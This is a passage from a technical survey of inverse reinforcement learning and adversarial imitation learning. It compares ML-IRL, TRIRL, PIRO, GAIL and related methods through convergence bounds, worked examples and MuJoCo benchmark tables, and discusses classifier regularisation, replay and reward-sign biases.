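The same recursion shows what extra policy steps buy. With n policy steps per reward step, the bound on the error in the last Q becomes 2Lδγ^(n−1)/(1 − γⁿ):

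| Policy steps per reward step | Bound at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 200 Lδ |
| 10 | 19 Lδ |
| 100 | 1.2 Lδ |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 Lδ |

Taking ten policy steps per reward step helps about as much as making each reward step a tenth as long, which would give a bound of 20Lδ. Until n, the number of policy steps per reward step, reaches roughly 1/(1 − γ), the bound depends mostly on how far the reward moves per policy step, so many small reward steps work about as well as a few large ones. Beyond that point, the error shrinks exponentially with extra policy steps, and the method is in effect solving the inner problem.

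### How loose the bound is

The stay-or-leave example (γ = 0.9, α = 1) behaves far better than the worst case. There, one policy step from a coin flip happened to match the expert's 6.6 discounted stays at a reward of 1, when the correct reward is about 0.25. Suppose that the outer loop carries on from this false match, adding 0.05 times the gap in stays to the reward each round:

| Round | Reward for staying | Learner's stays after one policy step | Stays of the soft-optimal policy |
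|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 6.6 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| 7 | 0.28 | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

The false match lasts one round. From round 3 on, the error in Q stays below 0.1, far less than the error of 34 that the bound allows for reward changes of 0.17. Soft policy iteration converges quadratically near the optimum, so once the policy is close, a single step almost solves the problem for a slightly different reward.

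Exact policy evaluation accounts for much of the speed of convergence. If each round makes only one sweep of soft value iteration, the value estimates lag behind the reward. Near the solution, the reward then spirals towards it, and the error shrinks by about 7.5 per cent per round. With a full solution, or one policy step with exact evaluation, the error shrinks by about 78 per cent per round. A partly trained critic is probably closer to the single sweep.

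### ML-IRL on benchmarks

Nobody can evaluate a policy exactly on a simulated robot, so Zeng and colleagues replace the policy step with soft actor-critic. In each round, they continue training the previous round's networks on ten episodes, draw five trajectories each from the expert and the learner, and make one gradient update to the reward. The reward network's learning rate is a thirtieth of the policy's. An episode in MuJoCo, the physics simulator behind these benchmarks, lasts up to 1,000 steps, so this "single-loop" method trains the policy on up to 10,000 environment steps before each reward update, which is somewhere between one policy step and a full solution.

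Every method received a single demonstration, and the results are averages over six random seeds. One of the baselines, f-IRL (2020), learns a reward on states by matching how often the expert visits them. It also alternates single updates of the policy and the reward, but has no convergence proof.

| Task | Behaviour cloning | GAIL | IQ-Learn | f-IRL | ML-IRL, state-only reward | ML-IRL, state-action reward | Expert |
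|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 20 | 2,816 | 2,981 | 3,075 | 3,090 | 3,122 | 3,593 |
| HalfCheetah | −2 | 3,302 | 4,176 | 4,376 | 4,473 | 4,087 | 5,098 |
| Walker | −14 | 1,113 | 3,961 | 4,464 | 4,380 | 4,505 | 5,344 |
| Ant | 760 | 1,154 | 4,363 | 4,572 | 4,675 | 4,984 | 5,926 |
| Humanoid | 78 | 3,016 | 5,227 | 5,244 | 5,390 | 5,241 | 5,351 |

Zeng and colleagues could not reproduce IQ-Learn's published results on Ant and Humanoid, so those two entries come from the original IQ-Learn paper. ML-IRL has the best score in every row, but its lead over f-IRL is small. On Hopper, the lead is 47 points, while both methods' scores have a spread of more than 200. Using five or ten demonstrations instead of one did not consistently improve scores (on Walker, the state-action version fell from 4,505 to 4,114), so the remaining gap to the expert probably comes from the optimisation rather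 than a shortage of data.

The methods differ more clearly in the transfer test. Each learned a reward from one demonstration by an intact ant, and a new policy then trained on that reward in an ant with two disabled legs. ML-IRL's state-only reward produced a score of 187.69, f-IRL's 156.45 and adversarial IRL's 130.3. IQ-Learn, which learns a soft Q-function instead of an explicit reward, scored −1.04. Training on the true reward gave 320.15, so ML-IRL reached a little under 60 per cent of that score. The state-only restriction explains part of ML-IRL's result, since f-IRL has the same restriction and came second.

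### When the policy step uses samples

The ML-IRL theorem assumes an exact Q-function and infinitely long trajectories. Renard and colleagues remove both assumptions in the finite tabular setting. They continue each sampled trajectory with probability γ after every step, so a reward h steps ahead enters the sum with probability γʰ. This reproduces discounting in expectation and gives trajectories an average length of 1/(1 − γ) steps. Their algorithm runs for T rounds, each with one policy step and one reward step estimated from samples. The reward step size is proportional to 1/√T, and the algorithm returns the average of the reward functions it produced along the way.

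The analysis involves two errors, the policy's lag behind the current reward and the reward player's regret. The regret is how much worse the player's choices did than the best fixed reward in hindsight. Both errors fall as 1/√T. An expected number of samples of order 1/ε² is therefore enough to find a reward under which the expert's soft return falls short of the best possible by at most ε plus the realisability error of the reward class.

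Getting a policy close to the expert's takes more samples. The expert's shortfall in soft return equals α/(1 − γ) times the KL divergence from the expert's policy to the soft-optimal policy for the recovered reward, averaged over the states the expert visits. A KL divergence is at least twice the square of the total variation distance. To bring the policies within ε of each other in every state, the shortfall has to be of order ε², which takes about 1/ε⁴ samples. A tenfold improvement takes a hundred times as many samples for the reward and ten thousand times as many for the policy. The policy bound depends on the square root of the realisability error, so an error of 0.01 in the reward class can leave a distance of order 0.1 between the policies.

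Renard and colleagues assume a simulator that can start from any state-action pair, and rewards of the form w · φ, where the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1. The learner's policies must also visit each state often enough relative to the soft-optimal policies, and the policy result requires an expert who visits every state. A starting distribution that covers all states satisfies both conditions. Each round needs fresh trajectories from every state-action pair, which Renard and colleagues concede may be infeasible in large problems. The bounds hold on average over runs but aren't guaranteed for any single run. They count only environment samples, not demonstrations.

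The benchmarks use neural networks rather than tabular problems with linear rewards. In *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Overparameterization*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) analyse two-layer networks for both the reward and the soft Q-function. One version of their algorithm has an inner loop that starts with two soft Q-learning steps and adds one more each round, so the total after K rounds is of order K². Their single-loop version makes one soft Q-learning step per reward step and relies on different step sizes to make the Q-function change faster than the reward.

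They prove that the single-loop version comes within ε of a globally optimal reward after a number of steps of order ε⁻⁸. This is a stronger guarantee than ML-IRL's theorem, which for networks gives only a stationary point, but halving ε multiplies the bound on the number of steps by 256. The proof assumes a finite action set and very wide networks in which only the lower layer is trained. Such networks are almost linear in their weights near the starting point. The theorem justifies single policy steps in principle, but the bound is too large to be useful for planning a training run.

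### Correcting the reward to fit the policy

With small reward steps, the policy stays near the soft-optimal one without reaching it. In *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (TRIRL), Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026) stop optimising the policy before it is optimal for the new reward, then change the reward to one for which that policy is optimal.

Start from a reward r and its soft-optimal policy π_r, with α = 1, and propose a new reward r̃. The learner optimises its policy for r̃ inside a trust region, which is a limit on the average KL divergence from π_r. Let η ≥ 0 be the Lagrange multiplier of that limit. The policy then maximises

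E[ Σ γᵗ ( r̃(sₜ, aₜ) + H(π(· | sₜ)) − η KL( π(· | sₜ) ‖ π_r(· | sₜ) ) ) ].

The KL term splits into an entropy part and a reward part, as it did for the reference policy. This leaves an entropy bonus with weight 1 + η and a reward of r̃ + η log π_r. Dividing everything by 1 + η gives an ordinary soft problem at temperature 1 with the reward

(r̃ + η log π_r) / (1 + η).

Since π_r is soft-optimal for r, the soft Bellman equations give log π_r(a | s) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s). That is r plus potential-based shaping, and shaping doesn't change the best policy. The trust-region policy is therefore exactly soft-optimal for

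**r_new = (r̃ + ηr) / (1 + η) = r + (r̃ − r) / (1 + η).**

If r̃ is a step of size ε from r, then r_new is a step of size ε/(1 + η) in the same direction. The derivation works for any proposed reward.

In the two-action example, suppose θ is currently 0, so the policy picks each action with probability 0.5, and the proposed value is 2. With η = 1, the best policy satisfies 2 log(p/(1 − p)) = 2, so p = 0.731. This is the soft-optimal policy for θ = 1, halfway between the current and proposed values. The algorithm keeps θ = 1 as its new reward, so the next round starts with a policy that is exactly soft-optimal for its reward.

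Diwan and colleagues choose the direction from the ratio of expert to learner visits. Their proposal is

r̃ = (1 − ε) r + εβ log(d_E/d_π),

where β sets how much matching the expert counts against entropy. A classifier estimates the log-ratio, much as in GAIL, but GAIL's reward uses only the current classifier, whereas this one is a running average in which old classifiers fade. The paper proves that the update never points against the gradient of the dual objective. From this its authors conclude that the method improves monotonically. Strictly, the argument guarantees improvement only for small enough steps, and it doesn't say how small. The learner also has to find the true optimum within the trust region, which is a shorter search than a full solution but still a search.

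The implementation differs from the theory in a few ways. It optimises the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that discards its data after each update. The best-performing variant enforces the trust region separately in every state and uses the largest multiplier in the batch as η. The derivation needs one multiplier for all states, so the corrected reward and the policy no longer match exactly. Another variant, closer to the theorem, sets η as a penalty weight, starting between 60 and 100. At η = 60, a proposed step of 0.5 shrinks to 0.008, so the reward again changes slowly.

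### What TRIRL's experiments found

The tests, all in simulation, covered five MuJoCo tasks, a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot, and a humanoid Unitree G1 learning to walk and run. The G1 demonstrations were motion-capture recordings without actions, and each of the other tasks had 30 demonstrations. Diwan and colleagues tuned every method separately for each task and ran 20 seeds. On a scale where the expert scores 1, the average over the middle half of the runs was 0.79 for the main variant, 0.63 for the fixed-penalty variant, 0.33 for GAIL and 0.18 for LS-IQ. The fixed-penalty variant did poorly on the G1, apparently because it controls the policy more loosely.

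LS-IQ may have been at a disadvantage because it uses SAC, which gains little from the thousands of parallel simulations that suit PPO. Diwan and colleagues retuned LS-IQ to run in parallel because the ordinary version took 12 to 18 hours, but they report that both versions reached similar scores.

On Ant, TRIRL with a store of 100 past classifiers took 82 seconds per million environment steps, while GAIL took 51. Across all tasks, TRIRL used an average of 7.6 gigabytes of memory, while GAIL used 1.1. The MuJoCo runs lasted about 30 to 80 million steps, whereas Zeng and colleagues recorded their scores after one or two million. TRIRL reduces the policy optimisation needed per reward update, but these experiments provide no evidence that it reduces environment interaction.

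The ablations support the correction. Setting η to zero in the reward update, which removes the correction, made performance much worse. GAIL with the same trust-region layer also did badly, so the layer alone doesn't explain the gain. TRIRL still beat GAIL on the three tasks tested when it kept one past classifier instead of 100. Raising ε from 0.01 to 0.99 lowered the Ant score only from 1.02 to 0.95 and the Walker score from 0.75 to 0.68. TRIRL also kept its performance on Ant when the classifier became nearly perfect, where GAIL usually fails.

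If the learned policy really is soft-optimal for the learned reward, then a fresh policy trained on the frozen reward should do as well as the original. Diwan and colleagues ran this test with a variant whose reward is linear in learned features, and compared it with adversarial IRL (AIRL):

| Task | TRIRL, original training | TRIRL, retrained | AIRL, original training | AIRL, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
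| Point Maze | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Ant | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Hopper | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.12 |

The Point Maze result is close to the theorem's guarantee. On Ant, the fresh policy scores almost a third lower than the original. Hopper is the clearest failure, because the original training reached only 0.49, below AIRL's 0.68, and retraining reached 0.36. The main variant had scored 0.81 on Hopper, so the feature-based reward probably lowered the score there. Retraining still works much better with TRIRL's rewards than with AIRL's, including on Hopper.

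TRIRL's rewards also transfer better, although not everywhere. They gave 0.89 on an ant with shortened, disabled front legs, compared with 0.42 for AIRL. They gave 0.63 on HalfCheetah with a headwind, but only 0.30 under Martian gravity.

### Limiting the change in the reward

One can also restrict the reward and leave the policy free. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) presents a theoretical procedure, TRRO, and a practical algorithm based on it, PIRO. Chen and colleagues modelled TRRO on trust region policy optimization, which limits each change to a policy so that its return never falls.

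At α = 1, the log-likelihood of the demonstrations under a reward is the expert's return minus the best soft value. Finding that value for a new reward means solving the inner problem again. TRRO avoids this by using the old policy's soft value under the new reward. That value can't exceed the best one, so this surrogate never underestimates the log-likelihood. At the old reward, the two have the same value and slope.

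Let Δ be the largest change in the reward of any state-action pair. For finitely many actions and bounded rewards, Chen and colleagues prove that the overestimate is at most CΔ, where the constant C depends on γ, the number of actions and the bound on the rewards. TRRO picks the new reward that maximises the surrogate minus CΔ. This difference is a lower bound on the new likelihood, and it equals the current likelihood when the reward is unchanged. The likelihood therefore never decreases if every round optimises the policy exactly.

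C is so large that the exact procedure never changes the reward, which is why the likelihood never falls. The surrogate can rise by at most Δ times the total difference in visits between expert and learner, and that difference is at most 2/(1 − γ). C is larger than 2|A|/(1 − γ)², where |A| is the number of actions, so the penalty for any change in the reward exceeds the possible gain. With γ = 0.9, two actions and rewards between −1 and 1, the surrogate can rise by at most 20Δ, while the penalty is about 111,000Δ. Chen and colleagues mention in a footnote that the search can get stuck at the old reward, and treat this as a known limitation outside their scope.

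The problem comes from making the penalty proportional to Δ. The surrogate has the correct slope at the old reward, so for small changes its error grows only with the square of the change. In the two-action example, the error is at most (θ − θ_old)²/8. If θ starts at 0 and the expert takes the first action 80 per cent of the time, the surrogate gains 0.3 per unit of θ. After subtracting θ²/8, the best step is to θ = 1.2, which raises the log-likelihood from −0.693 to −0.503, close to its maximum of −0.500. Limiting the reward change can therefore give fast, monotonic progress, although the published constant does not achieve this.

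PIRO drops the constant and penalises the root of the summed squared reward changes on sampled data, with an adaptive weight μ. It multiplies μ by 1.5 when the change exceeds 1.5 times a target, and divides μ by 1.5 when the change falls below the target divided by 1.5. SAC resumes training from the previous policy. The monotonic guarantee doesn't cover this version because its policies aren't exact and its penalty isn't the one used in the proof.

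Chen and colleagues ran PIRO with one demonstration per task and averaged five runs. It beat every baseline on four of the five MuJoCo tasks; on Hopper, GAIL scored 3,536 to PIRO's 3,362. On Ant, PIRO scored 5,967, compared with 5,382 for ML-IRL and 5,926 for the expert. On Walker, it scored 5,644 to ML-IRL's 4,795. PIRO also led on three maze tasks for the ant, but scored only 9.4 in the medium maze, compared with the expert's 26.9. On a task where a robot hand turns a pen, it scored 254 with ten demonstrations, compared with the expert's 1,063. Each round took 96 to 178 seconds, about the same as ML-IRL's 93 to 166 and far more than GAIL's 3 to 14.

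It is unclear how much of PIRO's lead over ML-IRL comes from the limit on the reward. The listed MuJoCo settings specify one reward gradient step per round. At that step the new reward still equals the old one, so the penalty is zero and does not affect the step. Taken literally, these settings make the update the same as ML-IRL's, and the difference in scores would come from other details, such as PIRO's larger reward network. The sensitivity tests fit this reading, since varying the target from 0.1 to 1 and the adaptation factors from 1 to 2 made little difference.

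### Baselines that change between papers

Chen and colleagues used the same demonstrations as Zeng and colleagues, and the two papers give the same expert score on Ant, 5,926. The baselines nevertheless look like different algorithms:

| Method and task | Score in Zeng and colleagues | Score in Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| f-IRL, Ant | 4,572 | 980 |
| f-IRL, Hopper | 3,075 | 362 |
| f-IRL, Humanoid | 5,244 | 470 |
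| GAIL, Walker | 1,113 | 4,158 |
| ML-IRL, Ant | 4,984 | 5,382 |

Chen and colleagues gave every method the same batch size and number of training steps but otherwise kept its original settings. That may be why f-IRL did so badly, when it had nearly matched ML-IRL three years earlier. GAIL's score on Walker, by contrast, almost quadrupled. These swings are several times larger than PIRO's lead over ML-IRL or ML-IRL's lead over f-IRL, so a ranking from any one of these papers reflects tuning as much as how far each method optimises the policy. Diwan and colleagues didn't compare TRIRL with ML-IRL or PIRO, so their experiments don't settle the question either.

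## Why joint training of reward and policy becomes unstable

GAIL and its successors use the latest classifier's output as the reward, instead of adding a correction to the previous reward as a gradient step does. This can cause oscillation even without neural networks.

In the two-action problem with α = 1, an expert takes the first action 80 per cent of the time, and each action's reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the expert's frequency to the learner's. If the learner starts by taking each action half the time, the first action's reward is higher by log 4, so the soft-optimal policy takes it 80 per cent of the time. The learner then matches the expert, both rewards become zero, and the soft-optimal policy returns to 50 per cent. If the inner loop runs to completion after every reward update, the learner alternates between 50 and 80 per cent forever. At α = 0.1, it jumps from 50 per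 cent to almost 100, and then to almost zero.

If the learner moves only part of the way towards each reply, it settles at 67 per cent for α = 1 and 78 per cent for α = 0.1. Using a half-trained policy prevents the oscillation here, although it biases a gradient-based outer loop. Diwan and colleagues attribute the instability of adversarial methods partly to rewards of this kind, which only correct the most recent policy.

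### Stale critics and replayed data

Small policy steps use a lot of data. GAIL could learn from four demonstrations, but its policy algorithm discarded its experience after each update and needed up to 25 million environment steps. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (DAC; Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) kept the transitions in a replay buffer and trained both the classifier and the policy from it. It used TD3 to train the policy, an algorithm that resembles SAC but has a deterministic policy and no entropy bonus. DAC needed about a tenth as many environment steps as GAIL on average and outperformed it on every task within the first million steps.

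The rewards attached to stored transitions go out of date, so DAC recomputes them with the latest classifier whenever it draws a batch from the buffer.

Recomputing the reward corrects only one step of the critic's estimate. Suppose an agent stays in one state forever, γ is 0.99, and the classifier lowers the reward for staying from 1 to 0. The critic's estimate is 100 and should now be 0. But the new training target is 0 + 0.99 × 100 = 99, because the next state's value still comes from a critic trained on the old reward. Even a critic that fits every target exactly needs 69 rounds to halve the error, and the classifier changes again in the meantime. The theoretical algorithm of Zhou and colleagues avoids this lag by refitting the value function on all stored transitions before every episode, working backwards from the last time step. Refitting this often would be slow with large networks.

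*Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis, 2020) tests two standard remedies for rewards whose scale varies. One divides returns by a running estimate of their spread, and the other, Pop-Art, rescales the critic as its targets change. Neither helped, and both made results significantly worse on Hopper and Walker. The paper attributes this to the running statistics, which still include rewards from old classifiers.

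Replay also affects the classifier, which should compare the expert with the current policy but is trained on a buffer of data from a mixture of past policies. Suppose the learner now matches the expert by choosing the first action 80 per cent of the time, but the buffer averages 65 per cent. The classifier's log-ratio is still 0.77 higher for the first action, so the policy overshoots. Weighting each transition by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability in the buffer would remove this error. Kostrikov and colleagues left the weights out because they are hard to estimate and can make the updates very noisy, and found that the algorithm worked well without them. Comparing the expert with an average of past policies can also be sound in its own right, as in the version of maximum-entropy IRL that Swamy and colleagues describe, but its guarantee applies to the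 average policy and not to the latest one.

In practice, keeping more old data usually helps. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents and found that in most environments it was best never to delete experience from the policy's buffer. The classifier also did best with the largest buffers, of up to three million transitions. However, subtracting the current policy's log π(a | s) from the classifier's output, as adversarial IRL (AIRL) does, worked badly with SAC because SAC's buffer contains actions that older policies chose.

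Later work has kept replay and added safeguards. Sen and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Enabling Off-Policy Imitation Learning with Deep Actor-Critic Stabilization*, use two critics and report that their method needs fewer samples to match the expert. Lessa, Boukheddimi and Kirchner (2025), in *Unlocking the Potential of Soft Actor-Critic for Imitation Learning*, trained a simulated four-legged robot with SAC on 1.95 seconds of motion capture from a dog. The SAC version earned a higher imitation reward than a PPO version, but each run's reward comes from its own classifier, so a higher score could also reflect a weaker classifier. The experiment is also only a mild test of stale data, because with 4,096 simulated robots running in parallel, a buffer of a million transitions holds just the last 244 steps of each robot, or about seven seconds.

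### When the classifier separates the data perfectly

Suppose the expert is always at position 0 on a line and the learner is at position 1. A classifier puts its boundary halfway between them, and its log-odds that a point x came from the expert are k(½ − x), where k is the steepness. Any positive k classifies both points correctly, but the loss keeps falling as k grows, so training keeps making the classifier steeper.

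| Steepness k | GAIL reward at the learner's position | Gain in GAIL reward from moving to 0.9 | GAIL reward at the expert's position | Log-ratio reward at the learner's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.039 | 0.97 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 0.007 | 0.011 | 5.0 | −5 |
| 100 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 50 | −50 |

At k = 100, GAIL's reward is practically flat around the learner, so the policy gets no indication of which way to move. The log-ratio reward still increases towards the expert, but it has become a hundred times larger.

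*Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) tested this problem on adversarial motion priors, a GAIL-like method for motion-capture data. With the policy paused and the classifier still training, the classifier's output was unstable and far from smooth. The paper proposes a non-adversarial alternative.

A gradient penalty directly limits the steepness of the classifier's log-odds, h. It adds λ(‖∇h‖ − 1)² to the classifier's loss, where ∇h is the gradient of h with respect to the state and action. This gradient is usually measured at random points between expert and learner data. In the example, with λ = 1, the steepness settles at about 1.2. Some implementations penalise the gradient of the classifier's probability instead. Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, which bounds the steepness everywhere, while a gradient penalty acts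 only near the sampled points.

Blondé and colleagues argue that a steep reward does most harm when a critic learns from its own estimates. An isolated peak in the reward produces a peak in the critic, which the policy then moves towards. An algorithm that sums rewards over whole trajectories averages out many such peaks. They tested this with a deterministic policy, a replay buffer and ten demonstrations of about 50 recorded steps each. Without a gradient penalty, the agent collected hardly any reward except on the easiest task. Spectral normalisation helped slightly and adding noise to the expert labels helped more, but the two combined fell far short of the expert. With the penalty, the agent came close to expert performance. On-policy GAIL, which uses only fresh data, reached peak performance without a penalty, and on Ant and HalfCheetah it did so sooner than with one. On Humanoid, the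 penalty still gave the best results.

The link between a smooth reward and a smooth critic follows from a short calculation. Suppose the reward changes by at most δ per unit of distance, and a small change in the current state and action grows by at most a factor L at each step. The reward k steps later then changes by at most δLᵏ, so the Q-value changes by at most

δ(1 + γL + γ²L² + …) = δ / (1 − γL), if γL < 1.

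If γL is 1 or more, the bound grows with the length of the episode, so even a smooth reward may lead to a steep critic. Blondé and colleagues prove a similar bound, δ/√(1 − γ²C), where C corresponds to L², but their constant is too small, and the critic can be much steeper than their theorem implies. For example, if the state never changes and the reward is δ times the state, then C = 1 and the Q-value has slope δ/(1 − γ), which is 100δ at γ = 0.99. Their formula gives a bound of only about 7δ. The mistake comes from bounding the square of a sum by the sum of the squares. The argument for a smooth reward still holds despite this error.

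Researchers disagree about whether the classifier or the policy should train faster. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made several policy updates per classifier update to reduce overfitting, and found that SAC made AIRL imitate much better. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains language models, instead makes several classifier updates per policy update, arguing that an undertrained classifier gives noisy rewards that the policy can exploit. It also replays old examples to the classifier and clips the rewards. Lessa and colleagues likewise raised the number of classifier updates to four on uneven ground. The number of updates means little without the step size and the regulariser, since ten small classifier updates may change the reward less than one large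 one.

### Reward scale and temperature

A steeper classifier also makes the policy less random. In the two-action problem with α = 1, a reward difference of 0.5 gives a nearly random policy that takes the better action 62 per cent of the time. If the classifier becomes ten times steeper, the difference grows to 5 and the policy takes the better action 99.3 per cent of the time. Its entropy falls from 0.66 to 0.04, although the ranking of the actions hasn't changed and α is still 1.

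The scale of the reward also limits how fast the policy can safely learn. In the example at the start of this section, if each policy step moves the learner a fraction η of the way, in log-odds, towards its soft-optimal reply, the process converges only if η is below 2α/(1 + α). That limit is 1 at α = 1 and 0.18 at α = 0.1, and multiplying the reward by ten has the same effect as dividing α by ten. A step size that was safe early in training can therefore cause oscillation once the classifier grows more confident and its rewards get larger.

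Automatic temperature tuning removes this sensitivity, because α rises and falls with the reward, but it also changes the IRL problem. The inner loop now maximises the ordinary return over all policies whose entropy is at least a target H₀. The reward player therefore minimises

max over π with H(π) ≥ H₀: E_π[return under r] − E_expert[return under r].

Multiplying r by ten multiplies this expression by ten, so if any reward makes it negative, it has no minimum. Otherwise its minimum is zero, which a reward of zero everywhere achieves.

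The earlier target entropy of 0.582 allows the two-action learner to take the first action between 27 and 73 per cent of the time. For an expert outside this range, the reward grows without limit unless the reward class caps it, in which case the cap determines its size. But if the expert is inside the range and takes the first action 60 per cent of the time, the expression is 0.131θ for positive θ and 0.331|θ| for negative θ, so the best reward is zero. With α fixed at 1, the learned preference would be 0.41.

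This matters less for imitation alone. The best configuration in Orsini and colleagues' study used SAC with an entropy target, and Lessa and colleagues also tuned α automatically. Both groups evaluated the policy, not the reward. Anyone who wants to interpret the reward or reuse it elsewhere has good reason to keep α fixed.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues raise another objection to using SAC as the inner loop of AIRL. They prove that if the expert is optimal in the ordinary sense, the reward recovered with SAC contains an extra term, γα E[log π(a′ | s′)], which depends on the policy and therefore on the original environment. They recommend learning the reward with PPO and using SAC only to train a policy on that reward in the new environment. The objection does not apply if the expert is soft-optimal, because the entropy term then belongs in the model and leaving it out would distort the reward.

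### Rewards that favour long or short episodes

Let h be the classifier's log-odds that a state-action pair came from the expert. GAIL's reward, log(1 + exp(h)), is always positive. Another common choice, −log(1 + exp(−h)), is always negative. If no reward follows the end of an episode, the positive reward favours long episodes and the negative one favours short episodes, as in the stay-or-leave example.

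Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate this with an expert that goes from A to B and then to a goal, where the episode ends. The learner goes from A to B, back to A, to B again, and then to the goal. Half of each agent's steps are from A to B, so an ideal classifier gives that step a reward of log 2 = 0.69. The step from B to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the learner's, so its reward is log 3 = 1.10. The step from B back to A gets a reward of 0. At γ = 0.99, the learner's route has a return of 2.44 and the expert's has 1.78, so the learner has no incentive to stop looping.

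On tasks where the agent mainly has to survive, the same bias can make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the classifier on Hopper with one that always outputs 0.5. The agent had no information from demonstrations but still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score and more than behaviour cloning. On two robot-arm tasks that reward speed, the positive reward failed completely even with 600 human demonstrations.

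Like LS-IQ, DAC treats the end of an episode as a state that continues forever, but in DAC the classifier learns that state's reward. An extra input to the classifier marks when the agent is in this state. In the stay-or-leave example, if each step after leaving also earns log 2, leaving is worth as much as staying and the bias disappears. With this correction, DAC quickly learned the robot-arm tasks. Kostrikov and colleagues found that calculating the final state's value directly, instead of learning it, was much less stable.

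AIRL's log-ratio reward, h, can take either sign but is still biased. Early in training, the classifier easily distinguishes the learner's behaviour from the expert's, so most rewards are negative and the agent learns to end the episode.

Orsini and colleagues confirmed the pattern on tasks where better behaviour meant longer episodes. The always-positive reward did much better than the alternatives without the extra state, but lost this advantage when the state was added. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues found in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) that the log-ratio and always-negative rewards did poorly on MinAtar, a set of small arcade games with episodes of varying length. They suspect that mostly negative rewards encouraged the agents to end their games early.

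### What the large ablation study found

Orsini and colleagues varied more than 50 design choices at once. They first trained over 120,000 agents with randomly drawn settings, then dropped the clearly bad options and trained over 250,000 more. The study covered four policy algorithms and seven ways of regularising the classifier. Its ten tasks were five MuJoCo locomotion tasks and five in which a simulated hand turns a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail. The door and hammer tasks each appeared twice, once with demonstrations from a trained agent and once with demonstrations from people.

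For each option, the study reports the 95th percentile of performance when all other options are set at random, which is roughly the best result a user could expect after trying 13 configurations. Performance is the average score during training, so the measure favours methods that learn quickly.

Spectral normalisation was the best regulariser overall. Gradient penalties, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) and weight decay (shrinking its weights) were close behind and about equally good. On HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker and Ant, well-tuned agents did very well with no regulariser. Regularisation mattered more on Humanoid and the hand tasks.

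These results seem to contradict Blondé and colleagues, who found a gradient penalty necessary on the same four locomotion tasks. The classifier's learning rate explains part of the difference. Unregularised classifiers did best at a rate of 10⁻⁶, less than a hundredth of the policy's, while those with a gradient penalty were much less sensitive to it. A classifier that learns this slowly has little chance to become steep. Blondé and colleagues replied that dropout and weight decay also make a network smoother, though less directly. Together, the two studies suggest that off-policy training needs some limit on how steep the classifier becomes, and that a gradient penalty is one of several ways to provide it.

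The ranking changed on the two tasks with human demonstrations. Spectral normalisation did worse than PUGAIL, which treats the learner's data as a mixture of good and bad behaviour instead of labelling all of it as bad. Regularisation helped more than it did with synthetic demonstrations, and smaller classifiers with lower learning rates did better. GAIL's positive reward worked better than the log-ratio reward, which had been best with synthetic demonstrations. Hiding the expert's actions from the classifier also helped with human demonstrations, although it hurt on most tasks with synthetic ones.

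The people in these recordings sometimes paused to think, and they decided for themselves when the task was finished. The learner always had exactly 200 steps, so it could not reproduce their timing. Orsini and colleagues suspect that this mismatch favoured GAIL's reward because the Jensen–Shannon divergence stays finite when an exact match is impossible, whereas the KL divergence behind the log-ratio reward can become infinite.

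The scores on human data are also a flawed measure of imitation because they partly reward departures from the demonstrations. On a scale where the demonstrators score 1, the best hammering agent in the first sweep reached 5.39, much better than the people it was supposed to imitate. Orsini and colleagues also acknowledge that two tasks are too few to establish a general ranking for human data.

Chirra and colleagues retested several of the regularisers on three MinAtar games, using Orsini and colleagues' settings. They compared GAIL's reward with a new one, which they found by having a language model write and recombine 200 candidate formulas. The winning formula is ½ · σ(h) · (tanh(h) + 1), where σ(h) = 1/(1 + exp(−h)), and it always lies between 0 and 1. These are the average scores, with the expert at 1:

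| Classifier regulariser | GAIL reward | Discovered reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Weight decay | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Entropy bonus on the classifier's output | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.73 | 0.85 |

Spectral normalisation, which performed best overall in 2021, was by far the worst regulariser for GAIL here, and GAIL did best with none. PPO trained the policies almost entirely on fresh data, so this result fits Blondé and colleagues' finding that gradient penalties matter less in on-policy training. It doesn't show that spectral normalisation would fail with SAC and a replay buffer.

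The discovered reward probably helps because it is close to zero for bad behaviour. At h = −2, which Chirra and colleagues associate with random play, GAIL's reward is still 18 per cent of its value when expert and learner visit a pair equally often. For the discovered formula, the figure is less than 1 per cent. On HalfCheetah, policies trained with the formula were also less random than GAIL's, with entropy close to that of an agent trained on the true reward. The formula doesn't correspond to a known divergence, so no theorem guarantees that the learner will match the expert.

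### What the entropy bonus stabilises

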